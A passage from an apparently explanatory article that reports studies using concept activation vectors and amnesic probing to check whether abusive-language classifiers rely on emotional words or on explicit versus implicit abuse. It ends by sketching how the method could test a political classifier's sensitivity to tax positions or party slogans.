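| Civil Comments | 0.67 and 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.04 and 0.05 | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.15 and 0.01 | 0.50 |

The error is an average over every possible cutoff for calling a text abusive. A classifier that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of sentence would score 0.50, and TweetEval did no better. It also responded most strongly to the concept, so in this case the internal test correctly identified the classifier that relied too much on emotional words.

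The match was less convincing for single emotions. In a test with anger words about groups such as teachers and doctors, Civil Comments and TweetEval had nearly the same average error (0.35 and 0.36), but their measured responses to anger were 0.02 and 0.17. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest that Civil Comments doesn't represent negative emotion as one coherent concept, in which case a single direction could miss it. They recommend the method only for comparing classifiers and warn that a good result doesn't mean a classifier has no flaws.

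An earlier study, *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022), used a similar method to explain why two general abuse classifiers often missed indirect hostility toward Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.69 on a dataset of mostly explicit abuse, but only 0.29 and 0.27 on one of mostly implicit abuse. The researchers found that the classifiers' sensitivity to the concepts of explicit and implicit abuse could explain the difference.

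Another method, amnesic probing, removes a concept from a classifier's activations and checks whether the predictions change. This tests whether the predictions depend on the concept, whereas the 2023 study tested whether the concept might be enough to produce the label regardless of context.

Neither study of abusive language tested a political classifier, but the method would transfer easily. To test for a position on taxes, a researcher could collect arguments for lower taxes in many different wordings and compare them with arguments for higher taxes from the same outlets. Random texts would be a poor comparison because the resulting direction might represent only the topic of taxation. The researcher could then take articles from outlets the classifier has never seen and measure whether moving their vectors toward the lower-tax arguments raises the score for "right". Repeating this with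 a direction for one party's slogans would show whether the classifier responds more strongly to the position or to the slogans.
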